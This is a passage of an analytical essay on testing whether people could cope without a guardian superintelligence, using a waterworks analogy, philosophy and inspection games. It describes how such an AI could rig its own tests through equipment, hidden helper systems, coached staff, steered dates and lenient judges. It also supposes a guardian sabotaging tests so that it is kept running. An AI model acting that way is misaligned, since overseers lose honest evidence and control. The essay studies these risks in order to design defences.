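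Philosophers still argue about whether Frankfurt refuted the principle. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* calls his argument bad. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out a common reply, the "flicker of freedom", which is that Jones could at least have given the sign that would have made Black act. An inspector doesn't need to settle this dispute, only to find out whether the guardian affected the repair. But the flicker points to a useful measurement, because a guardian on standby must also have a trigger, such as water pressure falling to a certain level. An inspector who knows the trigger can tell from the records whether the crew finished with plenty of pressure left or a minute before the guardian would have taken over.

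The inspector also has to know whether the guardian acted. Suppose ten mains burst in a year, the crew repairs seven and the guardian repairs three. The taps run all year, as they would if the crew had repaired all ten or none. If the guardian hid its rescues, like Tegmark's "protector god", the inspector couldn't use the water supply to judge what the crew can do.

Jones doesn't know about Black, but a crew living under a guardian would expect rescue. Some earlier examples in Frankfurt's paper are closer to the crew's situation. In these, Jones decides to do something, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. One version of Jones is too stubborn to care about the threat. Another panics, forgets his decision and obeys. A third takes the threat seriously but still acts on his original decision. All three do the same thing, and Frankfurt admits that it would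 be very difficult to know what had moved the third. Similarly, one crew might repair a pipe as carefully as it would with no guardian, while another closes a valve on a hunch because a mistake will do little harm, and both will pass if the hunch is right.

### How a bystander can fake an ability or hide one

Philosophers have run into a related problem with dispositions, such as a glass's tendency to shatter. On the simplest account, a thing is disposed to do something under certain conditions if it would do it under those conditions. C. B. Martin challenged this account in 1994 with the example of an electro-fink, a device attached to a dead wire that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dispositions*, 2006). The wire would carry current if touched, so the simple account classes it as live even while it's dead. A fink can also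 do the reverse and make a live wire go dead whenever something is about to touch it.

In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis imagined a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to make it sturdy if anything strikes it. The sorcerer resembles a guardian on standby, since neither intervenes until trouble comes.

Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described a different kind of interference, which Johnston called a mask and Bird called an antidote. For example, packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking but leaves it fragile. In another of Lewis's examples, someone who hates styrofoam hears a styrofoam dish being struck and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, so it mimics fragility without being fragile.

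| Interference | What the guardian would do when a main burst (invented) | Could the crew have repaired it alone? | How the crew would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink | Teach the crew the repair just in time | No | Able |
| Mimic | Close the right valve while the crew turned the wrong one | No | Able |
| Reverse fink | Order the only trained engineer out of the building | Yes | Unable |
| Mask | Take over after five minutes, when the crew needed thirty | Yes | Unable |

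The guardian can mislead an inspector without doing any of this during the test. Even if no main bursts, it's still true that the town would keep its water if one did, just as it's true that the dead wire would carry current if touched. But this is a fact about the town and its guardian together, and it would stop being true when the guardian left.

Lewis tried to repair the simple account by holding the thing's own properties fixed. On his account, a wire is live if touching it would make it conduct because of its present internal make-up, supposing it kept that make-up. For a waterworks, the question is what the crew could do with the skills it already has, without a last-minute lesson. Critics reply that this doesn't deal with masks, because a packed glass keeps its internal structure when struck and still doesn't break.

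Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple account by specifying the conditions more exactly. They say the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, but is not disposed to break when struck. Whoever is right about glasses, this approach is more practical for a self-sufficiency mandate, which can require the crew to be able to repair a main when no guardian will rescue them. But a test with a guardian standing by never meets that condition, so its results are indirect evidence at best.

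The expectation of rescue can hide whether people have a skill. One crew may know how to repair a main but wait for the guardian to do it, and would make the repair itself once the guardian had gone. Another crew may wait because it never learned how. An inspector who saw both crews idle couldn't tell which one had the skill.

One success under standby can be a real achievement. It shows that the crew could make that repair on that day, but not what the crew would do if it knew that rescue was gone. It might slow down to avoid mistakes, as the crew in the opening example did, or spend the previous winter learning to do better.

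### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan, in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, republished in 2025), described how expecting help can stop people from helping themselves. A simple example shows how this would work with a guardian. Suppose an emergency is certain to come. People who prepare lose 2 by preparing, and they always cope. People who don't prepare always fail, and they lose 10 if nobody rescues them or 1 if the guardian does.

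| Cost to people (invented) | Guardian rescues those who fail | No rescue |
|---|---|---|
| They prepare | 2 | 2 |
| They don't prepare | 1 | 10 |

If rescue were impossible, people would prepare, giving up 2 to avoid losing 10. If they are sure of rescue, they do better by not preparing, because they lose 1 instead of 2. The guardian can announce that it won't help, but once people have failed, a benevolent guardian will rescue them so that they lose 1 instead of 10. People can work this out in advance, so they don't believe the announcement and don't prepare.

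*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes a commitment problem as the inability to make credible threats or promises, and notes that such problems can arise even when everyone has all the relevant information. Explaining the mandate more clearly would not help, because people could fully understand why the guardian wanted them to prepare and still expect it to save them.

They would take the risk even without being certain of rescue. If they think the chance of rescue is *r*, their average loss from going unprepared is 10 − 9*r*, which is less than 2 whenever *r* is above 8/9, or about 89 percent. To get them to prepare, the guardian would have to convince them that there was at least an 11 percent chance it would stay out.

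If the guardian is always there, unprepared people are making the right choice, since they lose 1 and would lose 2 by preparing. ProMarket's account of Buchanan's essay makes a similar point, that the dilemma would disappear if the Samaritan were content to help people who made no effort. A guardian under a mandate can't be content with that, because it may one day be gone. People who think there is more than a one in nine chance that it will be gone in the next emergency should prepare for their own sake. But after thirty years of reliable rescues, they may well think the chance is much lower. They may also save 1 by not preparing, while the loss of 10 falls on their grandchildren.

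Sescon, in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, shows why the order of decisions matters. In what Buchanan called the passive form of the dilemma, the giver would rather not help people who work, but can't bear to refuse help to those who don't. There are then two stable outcomes. Either people work and get no help, or they don't work and the giver supports them. Whoever commits first can choose between these outcomes. A population that neglects its training has committed first, and the guardian has to respond.

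Sescon also argues that the dilemma arises only when help replaces effort. He imagines a farmer who works four hours a day. If somebody gives the household more food than it lacks, the farmer may cut back to two hours. If the household has spare land and somebody provides it with a tractor and training, the farmer may work eight. A guardian that supplied tools and lessons might therefore encourage people to practise, but a rescue is more like the extra food.

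### Farmers who expected a bailout

American farming provides some evidence that people respond to uncertain rescue in this way. Farmers can buy heavily subsidised crop insurance, but Congress has often paid them after disasters anyway. In 1980 it ended a standing programme of disaster payments and expanded the insurance scheme so that farmers would rely on insurance instead. It still paid farmers $6.9 billion for disasters between 1980 and 1988, and made further payments every year from 1990 to 2010.

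Deryugina and Kirwan (2016), in *Does The Samaritan's Dilemma Matter?*, estimated how much expecting this aid affects insurance purchases. Counties that suffer more disasters may both receive more aid and buy more insurance, so a simple comparison would mislead. Deryugina and Kirwan therefore used changes in aid that they could link to politics. Politicians have reason to court counties where many people recently voted for a third-party presidential candidate, because those voters are easier to win over.

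They found that a 10 percent rise in expected aid reduced the amount farmers spent on insurance by 2 percent. Farmers mostly chose less generous policies rather than giving up insurance. They also spent less on labour and fertiliser, and earned less from their crops. The result depends on the assumption that recent voting affected insurance only through disaster aid, which nobody can fully test.

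A 2 percent fall is much milder than the all-or-nothing choice in the table. But a farmer can't be sure of getting disaster aid, while a guardian that had rescued everybody for thirty years would seem far more dependable. Deryugina and Kirwan also describe an earlier study by Raschky and Schwindt, who found that countries receiving more foreign aid suffered more deaths from storms. They found no such effect for earthquakes or floods, so people may not neglect every kind of preparation.

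### Making rescue impossible for a while

The most direct solution is to make the guardian unable to help, even if it tries. Suppose a town's reservoir lasts 12 hours and the guardian's nearest repair machines are 48 hours away. If nobody in the town can restart the pumps, the water will run out long before the machines arrive. If the crew can check the distance, it doesn't need to trust the guardian's promise, though it would still have to trust that no other machines were hidden nearby.

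Two papers on AI design suggest that a well-designed AI might have reason to limit its own future choices. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) argues that an AI with the goal it proposes would make binding, open commitments about its future behaviour, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. Its forerunner, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), gives the example of a robot that can promise in advance to do task A if a person presses one button and task B if the person presses another, which lets the person choose the task. But both papers assume that the AI can make a promise it can't break. Nobody knows how to ensure that for a superintelligence, which might find a way around any constraint that people could build.

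Human organisers would also have to give up the power to bring the guardian back during the test. If they kept a switch for this, as Google's command centre can reverse its tests, the crew would expect them to use it. One of Buchanan's remedies was to hand the decision to an agent with instructions fixed beforehand. A time lock on a bank vault works like this, because the manager can't open it early even if someone pleads. A similar lock on the guardian would also stop the organisers from calling it back if an unrelated disaster, such as a pandemic, began during the test.

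People can have enough reason to prepare even if the guardian is able to rescue them in most emergencies. With the costs above, suppose a lottery disabled the guardian's help in one emergency out of five, and people didn't know which. Going unprepared would cost them 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 on average, so they would prepare. In reality, prepared people sometimes fail too, and eventually some would fail when the guardian's help was disabled.

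### Small failures and hidden rescuers

A guardian's promise to stay out is more believable when failure would do little harm. Suppose the guardian values an honest test at 4, on the same scale as people's losses. If people would lose 10 by failing, rescue would spare them 9 of that, so the guardian will spoil the test. If they would lose only 4, rescue would spare them 3, and the guardian will let them fail. But if they would lose less than 2, they wouldn't bother to prepare. With these figures, a test works only when people would lose between 2 and 5 by failing.

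The waterworks could use this range by testing its crew on the pipes that supply a park. If the crew failed, the park would have dead grass for a week, and the crew would be embarrassed, but nobody would be hurt. Success would be good evidence that the crew could make similar repairs elsewhere. It would be weaker evidence that they could cope if a hospital were running out of water, because they would be more frightened and have less time.

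Another option is to let people believe rescue is gone while secretly keeping it available. They would have every reason to prepare, and nobody would die if they failed. An inspector who knew the secret could count each rescue as a failure, so the test could produce useful results.

People would eventually notice the rescues and come to expect them. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record. If the guardian has rescued people after every one of *n* failures, the rule puts the chance of rescue after the next failure at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight rescues that is 90 percent, just above the level at which people stop preparing. A guardian could disguise its rescues as luck, but people would then overrate their own ability. Deceiving a whole population about its safety would also prepare it poorly to govern itself.

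### The instructor who leaves the aircraft

Flying schools have a respected way to withdraw rescue. A student pilot first flies with an instructor who can take over the controls. When the instructor thinks the student is ready, the student flies alone, usually making a few take-offs and landings at a familiar airfield in good weather. In the United States, the instructor must first train the student in a list of manoeuvres, including emergency procedures, and sign the student's logbook.

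Students on their first solo flight know that nobody else can take the controls, because they can see that the other seat is empty. The instructor may still advise them by radio. The aircraft is lighter without the instructor, so it climbs faster than they are used to. Removing a guardian AI would probably also change people's work in ways they hadn't practised.

Earlier flights with the instructor on board make the solo flight reasonably safe. Suppose a student has made 30 landings in a row without the instructor touching the controls. If the student's real failure rate were 10 percent, such a run would happen only about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰). It is sensible to use success under standby this way, as evidence that people are ready for a harder test. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the student may fly differently when alone, and because 30 good landings don't rule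 out a 5 percent chance of crashing, which would be far too high.

A guardian AI would differ from a flight instructor in three ways. A superintelligence might be more like an instructor who could fly the aircraft from the ground, so people couldn't tell they were on their own by seeing an empty seat. Instructors also know how thousands of earlier students did, but a guardian would have no earlier cases to learn from because no civilisation has ever left its guardian. Finally, a student who isn't ready can wait another month, but a guardian might fail before people had learned to manage without it.

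### Letting people come to harm

Solo students choose the risk, and most of it falls on them. If the waterworks crew failed a test without rescue, hospital patients who had never agreed to take part might suffer. A guardian that could save them and didn't would be like a lifeguard who stays in the chair to see whether a struggling swimmer can reach the side. It would be a weak defence for the guardian to say that it only allowed the harm, because people had come to depend on its protection.

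The reply is that leaving dependence untested also puts people in danger. Suppose a national test were expected to kill 20 people, but repairing the faults it revealed would save 100,000 lives if the guardian ever disappeared. On average, the test would save more lives than it took if the chance of the guardian disappearing were higher than one in 5,000. These figures are invented, and nobody could estimate the real ones with much confidence. But refusing to test moves the risk to people who will live later, who haven't consented either, so it doesn't avoid the moral problem.

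This argument justifies some risk, but it doesn't justify a test that exposes patients when a test on the park would reveal the same fault. Organisers should use volunteers where they can, start with failures that would do little harm, and fix the faults they find before risking more. They would probably still have to stop short of fully testing the most dangerous functions, since nobody should release a pathogen to find out whether epidemiologists can contain it.

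A kinder guardian might find it harder to hold back. According to ProMarket, Buchanan thought helpers needed "strategic courage" to accept the pain of refusing help now so that people would become self-reliant later, and that modern people had become too soft for it. *Altruism and Strategic Courage* concludes that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show this courage.

A superintelligence might do better, since it could give proper weight to the distant future. Suppose refusing one rescue leaves people 9 units worse off now but persuades them to prepare from then on. If the guardian expects them to face two emergencies after it has gone, preparing will leave them 8 units better off each time, or 16 in total. Refusing would then be benevolent, and people who understood this would have reason to believe the guardian's warning. The dilemma can therefore be escaped, but people would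 have to trust the guardian's forecast of its own disappearance, and somebody might have to suffer the first refusal before the rest believed the guardian.

### Power that nobody uses

The political philosopher Philip Pettit would object to the standby guardian even if it never stepped in. As Sparrow (2023) explains in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Pettit holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, that is, without having to answer to the other's interests and opinions. On this view, people who can do as they like only because a more powerful party allows it are not free. Sparrow applies this to a benevolent superintelligence and concludes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". People can keep a government in check because they can overthrow it, but they would have no such check on a superintelligence.

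On this view, a crew that repaired every main while a guardian looked on would have shown skill but not independence, because it would still be working by the guardian's permission. Letting people refuse rescue would reduce the problem only if the guardian couldn't overrule them. This is a reason, separate from accurate scoring, to want rescue to be impossible, at least for a time.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that domination by the right kind of agent may not be so bad. He points out that Sparrow's argument would also give us a reason to want God not to exist. He then imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack any alien civilisation that has, or is close to building, a superintelligent AI, and thinks it would be better to have an AI that could stop the attack. He compares this to the power parents should have over their children. He wants people to have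 as much freedom as possible without ruling out interference that would be right, though he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

Luck adds that preventing harm doesn't always justify interfering. It would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one from burning a child with a cigarette. A guardian that followed this rule would let people make small mistakes and prevent terrible ones. That seems humane, but it would leave standby rescue in place for the emergencies that matter most for a self-sufficiency mandate. Even if Luck's reply shows that a guardian's power over people is acceptable, the guardian could still break down.

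Self-government would be especially hard to test under such a rule. Suppose the guardian leaves a parliament alone but would block any law that was certain to cause a famine. Members who expect it to step in have less reason to study farm bills closely. If they pass only sensible laws for ten years, they may have become good legislators, or they may never have been tempted to pass a disastrous one. Finding out how they would vote without a guardian would mean letting a bad law take effect, and the harm might not appear until long after the test had ended.

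## How a superintelligence could shape a test it is absent from

Suppose the organisers have ruled out rescue. The guardian AI is off, nobody can bring it back for a year, and the waterworks crew knows this. But the guardian had thirty years to prepare, and may have chosen the pumps, trained the crew and advised the people who wrote the test. Autopilots and servers can't do any of this, so the earlier cases offer little guidance on such influence.

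### Five ways to prepare a result

The guardian could leave behind good equipment that hides the crew's lack of skill. Suppose the crew can repair only half the pumps that break. With old pumps, ten break in a month and five stay broken. If the guardian replaced every pump in the spring, perhaps only one would break, and an inspector who looked only at the taps would think the crew was excellent. The new pumps help the town while they last. But if they last 15 years and nobody in the town can make or buy another, the crew could pass every annual test for over a decade before the water stopped.

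The guardian could leave other AI systems running during the test. The pump controllers might be able to plan ahead, or the company that supplies spare parts might use a scheduling program that the guardian wrote. An inspector who checked only that the guardian itself was off would miss both.

A guardian AI could choose and coach the people who are tested. If only 10 of the 100 technicians could run the waterworks without the guardian, it might have put all 10 on the shift that inspectors usually test. It could have done this over many years through ordinary promotions, each with a sensible reason. It could also have drilled the crew in the 20 faults that inspectors set most often. The crew would then repair those faults perfectly but might be unable to repair any others.

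The superintelligence could influence the date and scenario of the test. After thirty years it would know the inspectors well and might predict what they would choose. It might also steer their choice, for example by scheduling so much maintenance that only one week in the year looked suitable for a test.

Finally, it could influence the pass mark and the judges. If legislators accept its advice that a burst water main can wait 24 hours, a crew that takes 20 hours will pass, even if the hospital needed water within two. This is probably the most worrying of the five, because it works no matter how badly the crew performs.

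Current AI has shown a little of what this would take. Researchers have found that some models can recognise when somebody is testing them, which a guardian would have to do before it could prepare for a test. The evidence on persuasion is more mixed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly shifted it by 21 points.

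That is reassuring about covert persuasion by today's chatbots. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that AI's persuasive power in studies has carried over to the real world. But a guardian would have decades instead of eight weeks, and could affect what the judges read and whom they met. It also wouldn't need to be covert, because people who trusted it would ask its advice on the pass mark.

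The effects of open persuasion seem to fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI shifted people's views by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation, but the shift was only 1.9 points when the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026. Some months away from the guardian might therefore weaken its influence on judges, but they would be less likely to lose what they had learned from its textbooks over a career.

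### Being able to rig a test and having a reason to

A guardian that could rig a test might have no reason to do so. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show in *Agent Incentives* how to look for such reasons with a causal influence diagram. The diagram contains the AI's decision, the score it is trying to maximise and the things in between, with arrows running from causes to effects. The AI can have what they call an instrumental control incentive over something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its score, which means the AI must be able to change the thing and the change must affect its score.

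Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward whenever the user clicks. The user's opinions affect the clicks, and the posts affect the user's later opinions, so the system has a reason to change those opinions. It might show posts that stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. The system would also benefit if the user had started out with different opinions, but it has no incentive to control the initial opinions because it can't change the past.

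Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts, based on the user's original preferences. The system would then get no reward for changing the user's preferences, but it would still have an incentive to show posts the user likes.

If people reward a guardian whenever a crew passes, it has a reason to use all five methods. Making its reward independent of the test would remove that reason, but might also remove its reason to teach the crew. The guardian could also have reasons that nobody deliberately built in. For example, a benevolent guardian might expect a bad result to cause a panic that would hurt people, and arrange a good result to prevent it.

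The guardian might even want people to fail, if it believed they were safer with it running and a failed test would lead them to keep it. It could then leave the crew with poor manuals and pumps that are hard to use. Passing would take more skill than it appeared to, so a failure would be weaker evidence about the crew's ability. An inspector therefore needs to know what happens to the guardian after each result.

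*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives, which depend on whether control would benefit the AI, from intentions, which depend on why the AI chose what it did. Inspectors probably can't discover a superintelligence's intentions, but they have a better chance of finding its incentives, since people may have set up its rewards. The diagram doesn't show how strong each incentive is, though.

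### Making only one path count

The waterworks diagram begins with everything the guardian did before the test. One path runs through the crew's skill to the test result. Five other paths reach the result through the equipment, the AI systems left running, the choice of staff, the date and scenario, and the judges. The result then leads to the guardian's reward. The self-sufficiency mandate is about skill, so ideally the guardian could earn its reward only through the path that includes skill.

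Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to do this. They first identify what they call the delicate parts of the world, which are hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Designers then calculate the AI's reward as if each delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour, whatever the AI actually did to it.

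In one of their experiments, an AI is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective, the AI's reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, though, the AI takes the short way.

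Suppose our crew would pass half its tests, and the guardian has a month to either train the crew or replace the pumps. Training would raise the pass rate to 70 percent, and new pumps would raise it to 90. A guardian rewarded for passes would replace the pumps. Under a path-specific objective, the pass rate would be calculated as if the old pumps were still in place. Replacing them would leave that rate at 50 percent, so the guardian would do better to train the crew.

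However, a system can still cause an effect after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommendation system whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. The new objective slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. Similarly, a guardian would replace worn pumps because the town needed water, but the new pumps would also improve the test results, and the inspector would still have to allow for that.

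The method also depends on drawing the right diagram. If the guardian installs simple pumps that the crew can understand, it improves both the equipment and the crew's skill, and somebody has to decide how much of the result to credit to each. Coaching is harder to handle because it works through skill. If the diagram showed "skill" as one thing, the method would reward the guardian for drilling the crew in 20 likely faults, so the diagram would need to separate skill at the faults in the test from skill at everything else.

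Calculating the reward is a more basic difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when effects unfold over several steps, experiments can't isolate the effect along one path, so somebody has to simulate what would have happened otherwise or make further assumptions. For a guardian, the simulation would have to cover thirty years of a town's history with different pumps, staff and judges. The guardian might be the only one capable of running it, in which case it would be calculating its own reward.

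### Low impact, and the helpers left behind

Another approach is to limit how much an AI changes the world, whatever its reason for doing so. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI an ordinary goal and subtract a penalty that grows with its impact. The AI maximises *u* − *μR*, where *u* measures success at the goal, *R* measures impact, and *μ* sets the weight of the penalty.

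They measure an AI's impact against a world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching it on. The comparison could use millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, because an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. Another measure is whether anyone could later detect that the AI had been active. For example, if nobody today could determine whether a certain person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person presumably had very little impact.

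A guardian that prevents pandemics can't have a low impact in this sense, since many more people would have caught the diseases without it. For a mandate, it would make more sense to compare what the guardian does before a test with what it would do if no test were coming, and to penalise the difference. That would discourage the guardian from replacing the pumps a week before an inspection, but not from keeping the town looking ready for inspection all the time.

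Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest exempting one channel from the penalty, such as the AI's written advice, so that the AI can do something useful. They warn that an exempt message can still be very dangerous. The guardian's lessons could be exempted in this way, but they might teach the crew only how to pass the test. *Low impact agency* (2023), a later review, concludes that even defining low impact is difficult, both in theory and in practice.

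The AI systems left running are a particular problem. *The subagent problem is really hard*, a short essay on the AI discussion site GreaterWrong, argues that switching off an AI achieves little if it has already created others to carry on its work. A limit on the original AI may not apply to the others. For example, an AI allowed only a certain amount of computing could use it to build a second AI without that limit. Even an AI whose goal is to shut itself down may have no reason to shut down its helpers.

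It is also hard to say what counts as a helper. The essay lists several unclear cases, including a corporation, an employee, scattered pieces of code that occasionally communicate, and an idea that spreads through the population. An engineer who follows the guardian's old instructions whenever the pressure drops might be a skilled professional or a part of the guardian that is still running. Methods that limit impact avoid the need for a definition by restricting an AI's total influence, including its influence through helpers. But those limits may have gaps too, and Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* examines how helpers can get round the limits.

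Several systems that are harmless alone can also be powerful together. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine using two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each assumes that the other is switched off and so expects its own answer to change nothing, but together they deflect the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein present this as a way to get useful work from cautious AIs, but it also shows how inspectors could be misled. A program that keeps the water pressure steady and another that orders spare parts may each seem too simple to matter, even though together they run the waterworks.

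An inspector could examine every program the guardian had written or altered. If a program could plan, the inspector would treat it as part of the guardian. After thirty years, the guardian might have written or altered most of the software in the town. It would be easier to test the crew somewhere the guardian had never worked.

### A date that nobody can predict

A well-known puzzle suggests that choosing a surprise date is harder than it sounds. Suppose an inspector announces that the guardian will be switched off on one day next week, from Monday to Friday, and that nobody will know the day in advance. The day can't be Friday, because everyone would know by Thursday evening. With Friday ruled out, it can't be Thursday either, and the same reasoning rules out every other day. The guardian concludes that there will be no test, so it is surprised when the inspector switches it off on Wednesday.

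Philosophers have long argued over the mistake, and *The surprise examination or unexpected hanging paradox*, a survey, cites attempts to explain it from the 1960s to the 2000s. One common answer is that the guardian can't consistently treat the announcement as certain, because believing it completely leads to the conclusion that it is false. The practical problem for an inspector is having a last possible day. The argument starts from that day, so it can't be made if the chance of a test is the same every day and there is no final day.

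Game theory offers more practical help. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces inspection games to work by Dresher and Kuhn on arms reduction treaties. In Dresher's version, an inspector has a few inspections to spread over a longer period, and the other side wants to break the treaty once without getting caught. Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use in June or July. If the inspector always picks June, the other side can safely cheat in July, but if it always does so, the inspector will soon switch to July. Each side therefore has to choose at random.

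*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for the best probability of inspecting in a given month. If one inspection remains for *n* months, and getting caught leaves the cheat no worse off than obeying would, the inspector should inspect this month with probability 1/*n*. That probability rises the longer the inspector waits, as it did for the hospitals, but at the outset every month is equally likely to be the month inspected.

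For a waterworks, cheating might mean that the guardian lets training lapse for a month and does the difficult work itself. The formula is weak here because once the inspector has used the year's only test in March, the guardian can cheat until January without risking another. Keeping the chance of a test the same every month would avoid this, but some waterworks, like some hospitals, would then go years without one. The comparison also fits new pumps and hand-picked shifts better than skill, since a crew won't forget much in one such month.

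The inspector can safely publish the odds of an inspection, as long as the result of each random draw stays secret. Von Stengel shows that if getting caught is worse than obeying, an inspector who publicly commits to a random schedule can do better than one who doesn't, because the other side then obeys while inspections remain.

Keeping a test's date and scenario secret from a superintelligence is harder. People are bad at choosing at random, and a guardian that knew the inspectors might guess what they would pick. Computer programs that generate random-looking numbers usually follow a rule, which the guardian might work out. A physical source of randomness, such as radioactive decay, would be safer. Each morning, a device using such a source could decide whether to hold a test. If it selected that day, the inspectors would switch the guardian off at once and draw the scenario only afterwards,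 when the guardian could no longer react.

Suppose the inspectors have a list of 200 faults, and the guardian has coached the crew in 20 of them. A fault drawn at random has a 10 percent chance of being one of the 20. If the inspectors draw five faults, allowing repeats, the chance that the crew has been coached in all five is 1 in 100,000.

A random draw can't help if the guardian wrote the list and made all 200 faults easy. It also doesn't remove influences that affect every day and every fault, such as new pumps, hidden AI systems and lenient judges. And the guardian might have tampered with the device that makes the draw. To guard against that, three groups could each build a device, draw a digit in secret, then add the three digits and keep only the last digit of the total. The result would be random as long as at least one device worked properly and nobody could choose the other digits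 based on the one it drew.

### What thirty passes are worth

Suppose the crew passes 30 tests in a row. If the tests are a fair sample of the emergencies people would face without the guardian, an inspector can say with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 10 percent. The calculation is the same as for the student pilot's 30 landings.

Now suppose the guardian has secretly arranged 90 percent of the tests so that the crew is bound to pass them, and that the crew passes half the others. The crew will pass 95 percent of all tests (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). The chance of 30 passes in a row is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. A competent crew that passes 99 percent of tests without help has a 74 percent chance of the same run. So the competent crew is only about 3.4 times as likely as the incompetent one to pass 30 tests in a row.

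| Share of tests the guardian has rigged (invented) | Pass rate of a crew that passes half alone | Chance of 30 straight passes | Odds in favour of the competent crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | About 1 in a billion | About 800 million to 1 |
| 90% | 95% | 21% | 3.4 to 1 |
| 98% | 99% | 74% | 1 to 1 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.74 to 1 |

If the inspector initially thought the two kinds of crew were equally likely, 30 passes with 90 percent rigging should raise the inspector's estimate that the crew is competent from 50 to about 78 percent. An inspector who started at 20 percent would reach only 46 percent.

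Running more tests helps if the guardian has left enough of them unrigged. With 90 percent rigged, 100 straight passes would favour competence by about 62 to 1. With 98 percent rigged, even a thousand straight passes would leave the odds unchanged, because competent and incompetent crews would pass equally often. If the guardian has rigged every test, a perfect record is slight evidence against competence, since a competent crew would occasionally fail.

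Inspectors with a limited budget should spend it on a few very well-protected tests, even if each costs several times as much as an ordinary one. In a test that the guardian couldn't influence, the competent crew would pass 99 percent of the time and the other crew 50 percent. Five straight passes would favour competence by about 30 to 1, which is far stronger evidence than 30 passes in tests that are mostly rigged.

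### Teaching the crew and teaching to the test

A sceptic could reply that no test can be protected from a superintelligence that had decades to prepare. The inspectors, their textbooks and their idea of a fair test would all come from a society the guardian had shaped. The guardian could have foreseen every precaution they thought of, and they couldn't list the methods that only a far greater intelligence would think of. Finding nothing wrong therefore wouldn't show whether the guardian was honest or very good at cheating.

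Someone more optimistic could answer that most of this influence is education. A good medical school selects its students, trains them for years and has a say in how to examine them, and nobody concludes that its graduates can't treat patients. If the guardian foresaw every fault an inspector might set and taught the crew to repair them all, the crew can repair them all. People who can cope in conditions that nobody planned for have a real ability, even if it came from the guardian.

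The sceptic is right that a test can't prove the guardian had no influence. But a mandate that forbade all influence would forbid teaching, which is the main way to meet the mandate. Influence should be judged by whether it would still help people once the guardian had gone. Rigging raises test scores by more than it raises people's ability to cope afterwards.

An inspector can partly measure that difference. Suppose one crew repairs 95 percent of the faults on the usual list and 40 percent of faults it has never seen, while another repairs 80 percent and 75 percent, respectively. The first crew scores higher on the usual test, but the second is better prepared to live without the guardian.

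A weak point in the optimist's argument is that a fault new to the inspectors may not be new to a superintelligence. The guardian could have predicted the unusual faults too and coached the crew to handle them. But the wider the range of faults, the more it would have to teach. If the inspectors could set any of 10,000 very different faults, coaching the crew to handle them all would take about as much work as training good engineers, and would have much the same result.

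Using varied and unfamiliar faults only works against cheating that changes the crew's skill, such as coaching. A hidden AI that controls the pumps or a judge who passes everyone will raise the score whatever the fault is, and a longer list of faults makes neither any harder for the guardian to arrange. Inspectors should therefore use varied and unfamiliar faults against coaching, and put their strictest security into finding leftover AI systems and choosing judges.

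Self-government is harder to judge this way. A guardian might teach legislators so thoroughly that they would vote exactly as it would have advised, even on new questions. They could probably run the country without it. But if people had switched the guardian off because its goals were wrong, legislators who had absorbed those goals would be a poor replacement.

### Who controls the switch, the scenario and the score

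A guardian could spoil a test by controlling any one of three things.

| Part of the test | What the guardian could do if it controlled this part | A safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The switch | Appear to be off while still working | Engineers cut its power and check with their own meters |
| The scenario | Set faults that the crew has rehearsed | Outsiders write the faults, and a physical draw picks one after the switch-off |
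| The score | Make a poor result count as a pass | Legislators fix the pass mark before the guardian starts work, and judges are people who have not depended on it |

Nobody fixing the pass mark so early could know what a waterworks would look like thirty years later, but the legislators could set it in terms that would still make sense, such as litres of clean water per person per day.

Outsiders, perhaps from a place the guardian had never served, would probably write better scenarios than people who had worked with it all their lives, because they wouldn't share its idea of a normal fault. But somebody who has repaired only hand pumps may not know what can go wrong in a modern waterworks, and learning from the guardian's manuals would teach them the guardian's idea of a normal fault. Working with retired engineers who trained before the guardian arrived might help, while there are any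 left.

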